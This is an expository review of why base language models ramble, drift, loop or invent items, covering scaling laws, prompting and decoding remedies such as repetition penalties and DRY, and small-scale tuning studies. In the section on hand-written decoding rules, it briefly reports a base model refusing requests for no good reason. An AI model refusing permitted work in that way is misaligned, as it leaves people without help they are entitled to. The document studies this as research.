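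In this example, the larger model predicts better because it answers less often. If the small model had instead listed requests 90% of the time, the larger model would have answered more often than the small one, but still only 30% of the time.

Better prediction does reduce errors. In the earlier example of the model too simple to separate requests from answers, it would remove nearly all the muddled outputs and double the share of answers.

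### How far away is the floor?

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on images, video and mathematics. The losses fitted the sum of a constant and a term that shrinks as models grow. The researchers interpret the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking term as the divergence between the data and the model, assuming that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the data distribution exactly.

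For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, their curve predicts that a billion-parameter model has a loss of about 3.14 nats per token, of which a better model could remove only 0.02. The billion-parameter model therefore predicts these photographs almost as well as any model could, and its samples should be about as varied as the photographs.

For language, the curve had no constant:

loss = (N / 1.47 × 10¹⁴)^−0.07

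Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters lowers the loss by 15%. If this trend continued indefinitely, the loss would approach zero, which could happen only if every text had a single possible continuation. Henighan and colleagues say that even the largest language models of the time gave no meaningful estimate of the entropy of language.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) put the constant back:

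loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E should correspond to the entropy of natural text. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that this formula predicts the losses of much larger training runs poorly, and gets worse as the gap in computing power grows. The formula's estimate of E is therefore rough, and it is hard to say how much further scaling could reduce a current model's loss. The argument still holds as long as E is above zero, which it must be, since people continue the same opening in different ways.

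The entropy is the uncertainty that remains given the text so far, and more context never raises it on average. A user can therefore lower it by writing a more informative prompt, even though the developer can't lower it by adding parameters.

The loss is also an average over all the training text. Documents that open with a bare request are probably a small part of that text, so a model can have a low loss and still predict them badly. Scale could change the model's behavior on such prompts a lot in either direction before its predictions settle at the true frequencies.

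Combined with the causes found so far, the argument leads to these predictions:

| Failure | Main cause | Expected effect of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Off-task continuations | Imitation | Small, once the model knows how often they occur |
| Running on | Imitation, plus small errors in the chance of stopping | Small |
| Drift | Prediction errors | Large |
| Loops | Decoding and prediction errors | Partial |

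### A small tuned model against a large base model

Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors judge outputs for prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On the language curve above, base models of those sizes would have losses of about 2.26 and 1.60, so GPT-3 was much better at predicting text.

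GPT-3 did better when the researchers put text before each request to make it follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for suitable text, and the team used the version that scored best with their reward model. This raised GPT-3's win rate against an InstructGPT of its own size from about 15% to about 29%, but people still preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

The test used prompts that customers had written for early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

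The experiment shows that 135 times as many parameters did not make up for the lack of tuning. It doesn't show that large base models ramble as much as small ones, because the two models differed in both size and tuning. The contractors also judged overall quality, and keeping to the request is only part of that.

Liu and colleagues report a more relevant result: DeepSeek-V3-Base, the largest of their six base models, was the least likely to answer a bare question. We would expect this if larger models still imitate their training text, but the six models were also trained on different text, so the difference may not be due to size.

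### Drift barely improves

If drift comes from prediction errors, it should shrink as models grow. Cao and colleagues tested this on 19 base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how far the average entropy of each model's own text exceeded its loss on human text. The two are equal for a perfect predictor.

On Wikipedia articles and stories, the excess scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05. At that rate, a model 100 times larger still has about 79% of the smaller model's excess. On code, the power was about −0.3, which leaves about 25%.

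They explain the difference with a simplified model that has seen m training tokens and goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once. Suppose the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. The chance of producing such a rare token is then proportional to:

m^(1/α − 1)

In the text collections, α was close to 1, and in code it was 1.5. Ten times as much training data would cut the chance by 54% if α were 1.5, but by only 19% if α were 1.1. More data teaches the model about some rare words and ideas, but it also contains new ones that appear only once.

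The measured rates are fairly close to this theory, though Cao and colleagues say that three collections are too few to establish the relationship. They sampled without truncating the distribution, so their result doesn't show that large models drift this much in ordinary use. It may explain why people truncate large models' distributions about as much as small models'.

So the table's prediction of a large reduction in drift is wrong for the model sizes tested. Under the decomposition, a larger model could still remove this error, but the decomposition doesn't specify how fast the error shrinks as models grow. For ordinary prose, it seems to shrink very slowly.

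### From repeating to inventing

Increasing model size helps more with loops, at least up to the size where Li and colleagues saw the improvement slow down. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) examines what models produce instead of loops.

Their main test had 95 list questions, each phrased as a heading such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by "1." for the first item. None had more than 15 correct answers, so every model had to run out of facts. They also used:

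- 100 list questions based on Wikipedia
- versions of those questions with made-up names, which have no correct answers
- the openings of biographies of 125 people, from very famous to very obscure

They labeled each item in an output as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier item, and mostly used greedy decoding. The Pythia models show the effect of size most clearly because all eight, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same text in the same way.

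Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less, but also invented more answers. This held even when the heading did not ask for 25 items and the list could end naturally. In that case, repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list as the models grew, while invented items rose by about half as much, from 2.9 to 6.2.

For the made-up names, the share of invented items rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to more than 30% in larger ones. None of the models produced a statement that the name was unknown.

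Ivgi and colleagues saw the same order within single outputs. Asked for 25 planets in our solar system, a model listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then repeated four of those names until it reached number 25. Raising the temperature, like increasing model size, produced fewer repeats and more invented answers, but it also reduced the number of correct answers.

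They regard inventions as a more complex fallback than repeats, and a more harmful one because users are less likely to notice them. But an invented title imitates ordinary text better than a repeated one does. Someone who writes "The following manga were drawn by" and an artist's name almost always lists different titles next, and hardly ever says they have not heard of the artist. A model that gets better at predicting such text will write more plausible lists, whether or not it has learned the facts.

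### How the lists ended

The base models generally did not stop after a list. Many started another one with "The following", and some wrote the same list again. After a list of halogens, one model added a license, a note for contributors and instructions for downloading a program about the periodic table. After a list of sleep phases, another wrote what looks like a reply on a programming forum.

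Ivgi and colleagues attribute this to training on fixed-length sequences. That can't be the whole reason, because such sequences often contain end-of-text tokens between documents. At least one base model, Llama 3 8B, did stop by itself when writing a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, though only after repeating most of it.

In another test, the prompt began with three short, complete lists, each followed directly by the heading of the next. These examples showed that a list could end when there were no more items to add. The Pythia and OLMo models changed little and still invented more than seven items per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often followed the examples and ended their lists early.

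The stronger models went on to start a new list on another subject. For a base model, processing the prompt better meant following the pattern of the document. A user who wanted one list would still have to cut off the rest.

### The case for scale

A larger model can make better use of the evidence in a prompt. It may respond to a label or phrase showing that an answer should follow, even when a smaller model does not. Scale should therefore reduce the number of cues a user has to supply, but it can't help when the prompt contains none.

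Munjal and colleagues compared base models' scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of grade-school word problems that each model solved in at least one of 20 attempts.

| Base model | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 56.7 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 90.8 | 95.4 |
| Kimi-K2, 1 trillion | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 86.5 | 83.3 |
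| Qwen3, 14B | 97.7 | 96.2 |

The examples added 17 points for the smaller Llama model, less than 5 for the larger one and nothing for Kimi-K2, which supports the idea that scale helps. But the smallest Qwen3 model also did well without examples, scoring 30 points higher than a Llama model five times its size, so something other than size must matter a great deal.

On clinical calculations, a less familiar task, examples still helped the large models, raising Kimi-K2's score from 76% to 89% and the 70B Llama model's from 52% to 62%. All these scores are based only on the answer, not on any text around it, so they measure whether a model can reach the answer with few cues but not whether it then stops.

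Small improvements in the loss may also matter more than they seem to. When Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to recognize objects, accuracy kept improving with model size, even at sizes where the loss on images had almost stopped falling. A model can therefore gain useful knowledge by removing the last small part of the divergence. In text, this could include how to keep to a subject over several pages, which affects few individual tokens.

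### Is it size or training data?

The decomposition treats the training text as fixed, but developers change it from one model to the next. Many now include instruction data, meaning requests paired with responses, in the training text for base models. This data changes P, which Q approaches as models get larger.

A small addition to the training data could make a base model answer much more often. Suppose a million documents in the training text open with a bare request, and 30% of them continue with an answer. If the developer adds two million requests, each followed by an answer, the share rises to 77%. At 500 tokens each, the additions total a billion tokens, or 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token training set. A perfect predictor of the new text would answer 77% of the time, and a fairly small model might too.

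Including instruction data in base models seems to be common. Arcee AI writes in *Trinity Large*, its early 2026 announcement of a 400-billion-parameter model, that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. VentureBeat reports that this data typically enters in the second and third phases of pretraining. Arcee AI therefore also released TrueBase, a copy of the model saved after the first 10 trillion of its 17 trillion training tokens, before it was trained on any instruction data.

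Even TrueBase was probably not trained purely on human writing. Arcee AI says the full training set had more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it rephrased by other models. The second and third phases had only 7 trillion tokens in total, so if all the synthetic text was used, at least a trillion tokens of it were in the first phase.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025) provides the best comparison at a fixed size. It describes two versions of a 36-billion-parameter base model, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without. ByteDance released both because such data might affect research on later training.

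| Test | With instruction data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 81.7 | 61.3 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 31.7 | 35.2 |

The data made a large difference to scores in competition mathematics and almost none in general knowledge, and it may have slightly lowered scores on the science questions. Someone who saw only the MATH scores might have mistaken the first version for a much larger model. But these benchmark scores don't show which version would answer a plain request and stop.

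*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* tests the effect of data more directly. The data used late in Olmo-3-7B's training included many worked solutions written by other models, and 83% of these began with "Okay". The researchers repeated this stage from the same starting point on 10 billion tokens of edited text, with the same data order and random seed.

The first edit replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. Before the edit, a model whose response had to begin with "Chicken" solved 2.4% of a set of competition problems, and in one case made up a new problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit, it solved 37.2%.

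The second edit also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short documents containing questions and answers. When a response had to begin with "Okay", the model now wrote another question instead of solving the one it had, and its score fell to 0.2%. With the number of parameters unchanged, editing a small part of the training text was enough to determine whether the same opening led to an answer or to another question.

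This makes it hard to tell whether size is the reason when a recent base model behaves well. Cao and colleagues have the same difficulty with drift, which improved slightly faster with size in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 than in the older Llama 2 and Pythia. They suspect the reason is that the newer models were midtrained on cleaner, less varied text, but they can't check because Pythia is the only one of the four families whose training details are public.

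To separate the two causes, someone would have to train base models of several sizes on the same text, without instruction data, and count how often each answers a plain request once and then stops. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The Pythia models share their training text, but the largest has only 12 billion parameters. TrueBase is large enough, but it comes in only one size, and Arcee AI's announcement includes no results on plain requests.

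## What is the least that makes a base model give one answer?

A remedy that changes only one thing can help identify a cause. For example, if a new prompt gets an answer, the old one was leading the model to continue the wrong kind of document. A rule that only makes stopping more likely tests how much of the problem comes from the model continuing after it has answered. The evidence is indirect, though, because most studies of these remedies have people or other models judge the quality of the outputs, and rarely count how often a model gives one answer and stops.

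### Rewriting the request

The simplest remedy is to write the opening of a document in which the answer comes next. For the moon landing, it could be:

> Our museum answers letters from children. Every reply is three sentences long. Mia, who is six, asked what the moon landing was. We wrote back: "

The words "We wrote back" change the speaker, so the next sentence should be an answer. Mentioning the museum makes a well-informed writer more likely. The stated length makes the answer likely to end after three sentences, and the program can stop the output at the closing quotation mark. Without that stop, the model would probably go on to a letter from another child, as would a perfect predictor. Rewriting the prompt therefore deals directly with off-task continuations and makes the end of the answer easy to find, though the model can still run on.

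Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, used this method in a competition to extract facts from language models, with the motto "Never ask a question". To get the area of a Russian lake, they gave the base model a prompt with no instructions. It stated the areas of other lakes in complete sentences and ended with "The total area of Vygozero is". The program cut each output at the first line break.

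### Examples in the prompt

A longer prompt can do the same for almost any request. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The team put all 4,600 words before each new request, and the base model continued in the assistant's part. After finishing an answer, the model ran on into the person's next turn, starting with the label that introduces it. The program stopped at that label, so the user saw only the answer.

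Askell and colleagues left models with no prompt out of the comparisons in which people judged answers, because these models would be very unlikely to keep to the format or produce the label. A prompt with one conversation seemed to work less well than the full prompt of 14. The full prompt lowered the programming scores of smaller models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, which fits the idea that larger models make better use of the evidence in a prompt.

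They also found a way to build the prompt's effect into the parameters, which they call *context distillation*. It trains a new model to minimize:

loss = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

C is the set of conversations and X is ordinary text. p₀ is the original model with the conversations in its input, and p is the new model without them. Distillation differs from training on the conversations themselves. In the paper's example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model trained on that list doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64. Human judges preferred the prompted model to the distilled one in about 53% of comparisons, so distillation kept most of the prompt's benefit.

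Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, needed only three examples. Their prompt, about 1,000 tokens long, describes a helpful assistant and then shows three questions with answers. Each answer takes up the question in a friendly way, lists several points and ends with a short summary. GPT-4 scored the outputs from 1 to 5:

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Clarity | Average words |
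|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base, headings only | 3.05 | 3.83 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B base, plain examples | 3.32 | 4.33 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B base, examples similar to the request | 3.98 | 4.52 | 157 |
| Llama-2-7B base, three restyled examples | 4.22 | 4.81 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 4.10 | 4.83 | 247 |

The headings in the first row mark where the request ends and the answer should begin, but they were not enough. Plain examples made the outputs much clearer and about half as long. The third row uses a method like the one in *In-Context Alignment* (2023), which searches a collection of requests and answers for those closest to the new request. Most of the remaining gain came from the richer style of the examples. A good part of the difference between base and chat models on such tests is therefore in the style of their answers, not in whether they answer at all. For the 70-billion-parameter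 Llama 2, a single restyled example raised helpfulness from 3.70 to 4.60, slightly above the chat version's 4.50.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the same prompt on more models with MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10 and includes a follow-up question. The base version of Llama-3-70B scored 7.71 on the first question and 5.09 on the follow-up, while the instruction-tuned version scored 8.96 and 8.51. The prompt contained no follow-up questions for the model to imitate. When the researchers added one to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

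They also took the examples apart. These are the scores on the first question:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers moved to the wrong questions | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The document account would predict this. Questions without answers make the prompt look more like a list of questions, so they work worse than giving no examples. Answers alone show that the document contains answers, and they help almost as much as question-answer pairs. When the answers don't match the questions, the model seems to continue that pattern too.

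The first row is harder to explain, since a base model with no examples scored only about half a point less than one with three. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Lin and colleagues' decoding settings, which were greedy decoding with a mild penalty on repeated words. With those settings, a base model seems able to produce good answers without examples. But on AlpacaEval, a larger set of requests, Mistral-7B won 2.9% of comparisons with no examples, 12.0% with one and 14.9% with ten. Decoding settings alone are therefore not a reliable substitute for an example.

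### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, left the parameters of Llama-2-7B alone and adjusted its next-token probabilities with a few lines of code. For each possible next token w:

P(w | text) = P_base(w | text) × P_rules(w | text) / Z

Z is the sum of these products over all tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The rules give every token a score r, and P_rules is proportional to eʳ. A score of +1 therefore multiplies a token's probability by 2.7 before the rescaling, and a score of −1 divides it by 2.7. There are three rules:

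1. The end-of-text token gets a score of 15 × n/250, where n is the number of tokens in the response so far.
2. Fifteen tokens get fixed scores. For example, "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because the base model often used such words to refuse requests for no good reason. Marks from the chat format get −4, while list marks, heading marks and the exclamation mark get +1.
3. Every token that has already appeared gets −1.5, which divides its probability by 4.5.

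If the base model always gives the end-of-text token a probability of 1%, the first rule alone raises that probability to 27% after 60 tokens and 93% after 120.

Hewitt and colleagues used length-adjusted AlpacaEval to compare the outputs with those of the same model after instruction tuning. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the comparisons.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Wins against the tuned version |
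|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% |
| With all three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the end-of-text rule | 10.4% |
| Without the fixed word scores | 16.3% |
| Without the penalty on used tokens | 14.3% |

Removing the end-of-text rule lowered the score most, so a good part of the base model's poor score comes from failing to stop. The three rules together add 22 points, but the losses from removing them one at a time sum to 32. Their effects must therefore depend on one another, and we can't divide the improvement among them. Presumably, stopping in time helps little if the answer has already started repeating itself.

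The third rule is also broader in the published code than its description suggests. It applies to tokens in the user's request as well as the response, so it discourages the model from repeating the question. Because Hewitt and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, some of the repetition the rule prevents may come from the decoding method.

The rules don't depend on the request, so whatever the adjusted model gets right about the subject must come from the base model. But the rules don't keep the answers to the point. Asked how US states got their names, the adjusted model wrote a general introduction to the United States, including its population and first European settlers. Hewitt and colleagues say only one of their three printed examples is really a good answer, though they did not choose the examples for quality.

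### Penalties on repetition

The usual remedy for loops is a *repetition penalty*. Before turning the model's scores into probabilities, the program changes the score z of every token that has already appeared:

new z = z/θ if z is positive or zero, and z × θ if z is negative

A setting θ of 1 has no effect, and common values run from 1.1 to 1.3. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out a flaw in this formula. Adding the same number to all of a model's scores doesn't change its probabilities, but it does change what the penalty does. Take a used token and a new token whose scores differ by 1, so that the used token has a probability of 73%. With θ = 1.3:

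| Scores (used, new) | Used token before the penalty | Used token after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 | 73% | 52% |
| 14, 13 | 73% | 10% |
| −6, −7 | 73% | 31% |

The share of used tokens with positive scores varies widely among real models. Hollows found that it was 17% in the smallest GPT-2 and 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The same setting therefore affects each model differently, which makes experiments that use it hard to compare.

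The penalty also applies equally to loops and to repetition that the text needs. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write data in JSON, a format full of recurring brackets, commas and quotation marks. The share of valid outputs was 97% without a penalty, 95.5% with θ = 1.1 and 23% with θ = 1.3. If the correct bracket has a score of 20, a setting of 1.3 lowers it by 4.6, so a token that was almost a hundred times less probable can overtake it. Lazaridis and colleagues saw similar damage in one of Google's Gemma 4 models. At 1.3, it made up commands in a program because it had already used the real ones, and the phrase "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus".

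Hollows corrects this by applying the penalty to the logarithm of each probability, which is equivalent to raising a used token's probability to the power θ before rescaling. This brought valid JSON back to 97% at θ = 1.3. But such a penalty is weakest in a loop, because a token with a probability of 0.999 still has 0.9987 after the change. On six of the seven models tested, no setting up to 10 suppressed repetition as strongly as the original penalty did at 1.3.

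A newer rule called DRY, for "don't repeat yourself", ignores single words and looks for repeated sequences. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe how it works. If the last n tokens have occurred before, the program lowers the score of whichever token came next on that occasion by:

λ × βⁿ⁻ᴸ

L is the match length at which the penalty begins. With the usual settings of λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2, the penalty is 1.4 for a match of three tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten. Line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks interrupt a match and are exempt from the penalty, to protect formatting.

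Weidmann and colleagues measured how often a new token extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens. Across three small instruction-tuned models, DRY reduced the rate from 12.4% to 6.5%, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary repetition penalty. Changing the scores equally often but without regard to repeated sequences had almost no effect (12.1%), so DRY's effect must come from matching repeated sequences.

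Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found that DRY's exemption for formatting lets some repetition loops continue. If a repeated line has at most six tokens between formatting marks, the penalty cannot exceed 4.3, however often the line recurs. A penalty of 4.3 divides the odds of the next repeated token by about 73. If that token was a thousand times more likely than all other tokens combined, it still has a probability of 93%, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 always picks it. In their tests with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had seven tokens or fewer between marks.

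A proposed alternative to the DRY repetition penalty counts repeats. If the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens c times, its score falls by 0.8 × 3ᶜ⁻², starting from c = 2. The penalty grows with each repeat, even when the repeated lines are short. Across 1,800 outputs in formats such as tables and lists, 150 looped until the length limit with DRY alone, one did with the counting rule alone, and none did with both.

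DRY can also interfere with reasoning, because a derivation has to reuse its own expressions. Weidmann and colleagues saw no meaningful loss on grade-school math with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but Chen and Wang measured losses of 2.5 to 14.2 points on two math tests with smaller models. The counting rule avoided these losses. DRY also reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10% when a user asked for exact repetition.

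Such side effects are hard to avoid, because a rule that looks only at the output can't tell which repeats are errors.

### How little training is enough?

The best-known case of tuning on few examples is LIMA, a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues. According to Lin and colleagues, Zhou's team tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only about 1,000 requests and answers, and the result often won comparisons with ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly everything in its original training and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use when answering users, a view they called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*.

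Zhao and colleagues later tested even smaller training sets. They trained base models on as few as 3 examples and as many as 4,000, and compared this with putting the same examples in the prompt. For Mistral-7B, the two methods scored almost the same on the first question in a conversation with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, only training kept improving the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, training needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompt, which had 20 to 30. But training was better for both models on follow-up questions, even though none of the training examples contained one. Adding more single-question examples to the prompt made the follow-up answers worse.

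Hewitt and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,030 answers from LIMA, leaving each request blank. This model won 43.3% of comparisons with a model trained on the complete pairs, while the base model won 2.4%. The result was nearly the same, 43.7%, for a version of OLMo whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data.

How can a model learn to answer requests without seeing any? It helps to split the probability of a good answer in two:

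P(good answer | request) = P(some answer | request) × P(good answer | request, some answer)

Suppose a base model continues a request with an answer 1% of the time, and 60% of those answers are good. It then gives a good answer 0.6% of the time. If training on answers makes it answer 95% of the time without changing the share of answers that are good, it gives a good answer 57% of the time.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models can already match answers to requests by comparing the probability a model gives the right answer to a request with the probability it gives an answer to some other request. Base Llama-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and the tuned version did so in 77.4%. The test is fairly easy, because the subject alone usually shows which answer belongs to a request, but the result supports the idea that base models can match answers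 to requests even when they rarely produce those answers.

The training answers don't even have to resemble the answers wanted. After training only on poems with their titles, Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests, and it answered the question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. It won 23.7% after training on mathematics problems and 14.6% after training on recipes. After training on chess games, it won only 2.1% and responded to nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves. The other sets may work because they teach the model to respond to a request and then end the text, which is most of what the three hand-written rules do.

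### Does tuning only select what is already there?

Lin and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that a base model already favors most of the tokens its chat version would write. They took the Llama-2-7B chat model's answers to 1,000 requests and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each point, given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences involved safety warnings and words such as "However" and "Thank", and these differences became less common later in the answer.

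High agreement of this kind is only limited evidence that the two models behave alike, because the base model always had the chat model's text to continue, and a few words from a tuned model are enough to narrow what a base model writes next. If the two models agreed at a steady rate of 77.7% per token, they would agree on ten tokens in a row only 8% of the time. Hewitt and colleagues note that a weak chess program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but that finding and correcting the other 5% could be very complicated. Their own rules suggest, though, that some of the most useful corrections for language models are simple.

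Other results don't fit the view that tuning only selects which kind of text a model produces. Lin and colleagues say that programming and mathematics may still need tuning. When Munjal and colleagues gave models 20 attempts at each of 500 competition problems, tuning raised the share that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved from 29% to 67%. If the base model had only been producing the wrong kind of text, 20 attempts should have closed more of that gap. Formatting may explain part of it, since the scoring program was strict about mathematical notation, and for another model a different scoring program reduced a gap of 10.8 points to 0.8. On clinical calculations, the same tuned Llama model scored 29% against its base version's 62%, though the sampling methods again favored the base models.

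Tuning can also make facts harder to get out of a model. In Khalil and Mourad's competition, a system built on the base version of Gemma-3-27B scored 0.684, while their best system for the tuned version scored 0.568. These systems differed in more than the model, so Khalil and Mourad also compared the two versions on the areas of 100 places, taking the most frequent of several sampled answers. The base version got 88% right, while the tuned version got 59% in its usual chat format and 58% with the same unfinished sentences the base version received, so the prompt can't explain the difference.

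Tuning does not always cause this loss. When the complete competition system ran on four pairs of models with only the parameters changed, tuning lowered the score by 0.085 points for both Gemma 3 models, 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and nothing for Gemma-2-27B. Something in how Google tuned Gemma 3 probably caused its larger loss.

Khalil and Mourad suggest that the tuned model forgot facts it had learned. As evidence, they report that the correct area appeared at least once among its samples for 69% of the places, down from 95%. Less varied output would also lower that figure, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has fewer chances to produce the right one. The loss of variety would not by itself explain why the most frequent answer became wrong so often. But a fact that doesn't appear in about ten samples may still be stored in the parameters. One could test this by briefly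 training the tuned model on unfinished sentences about other subjects and seeing whether the missing areas reappear.
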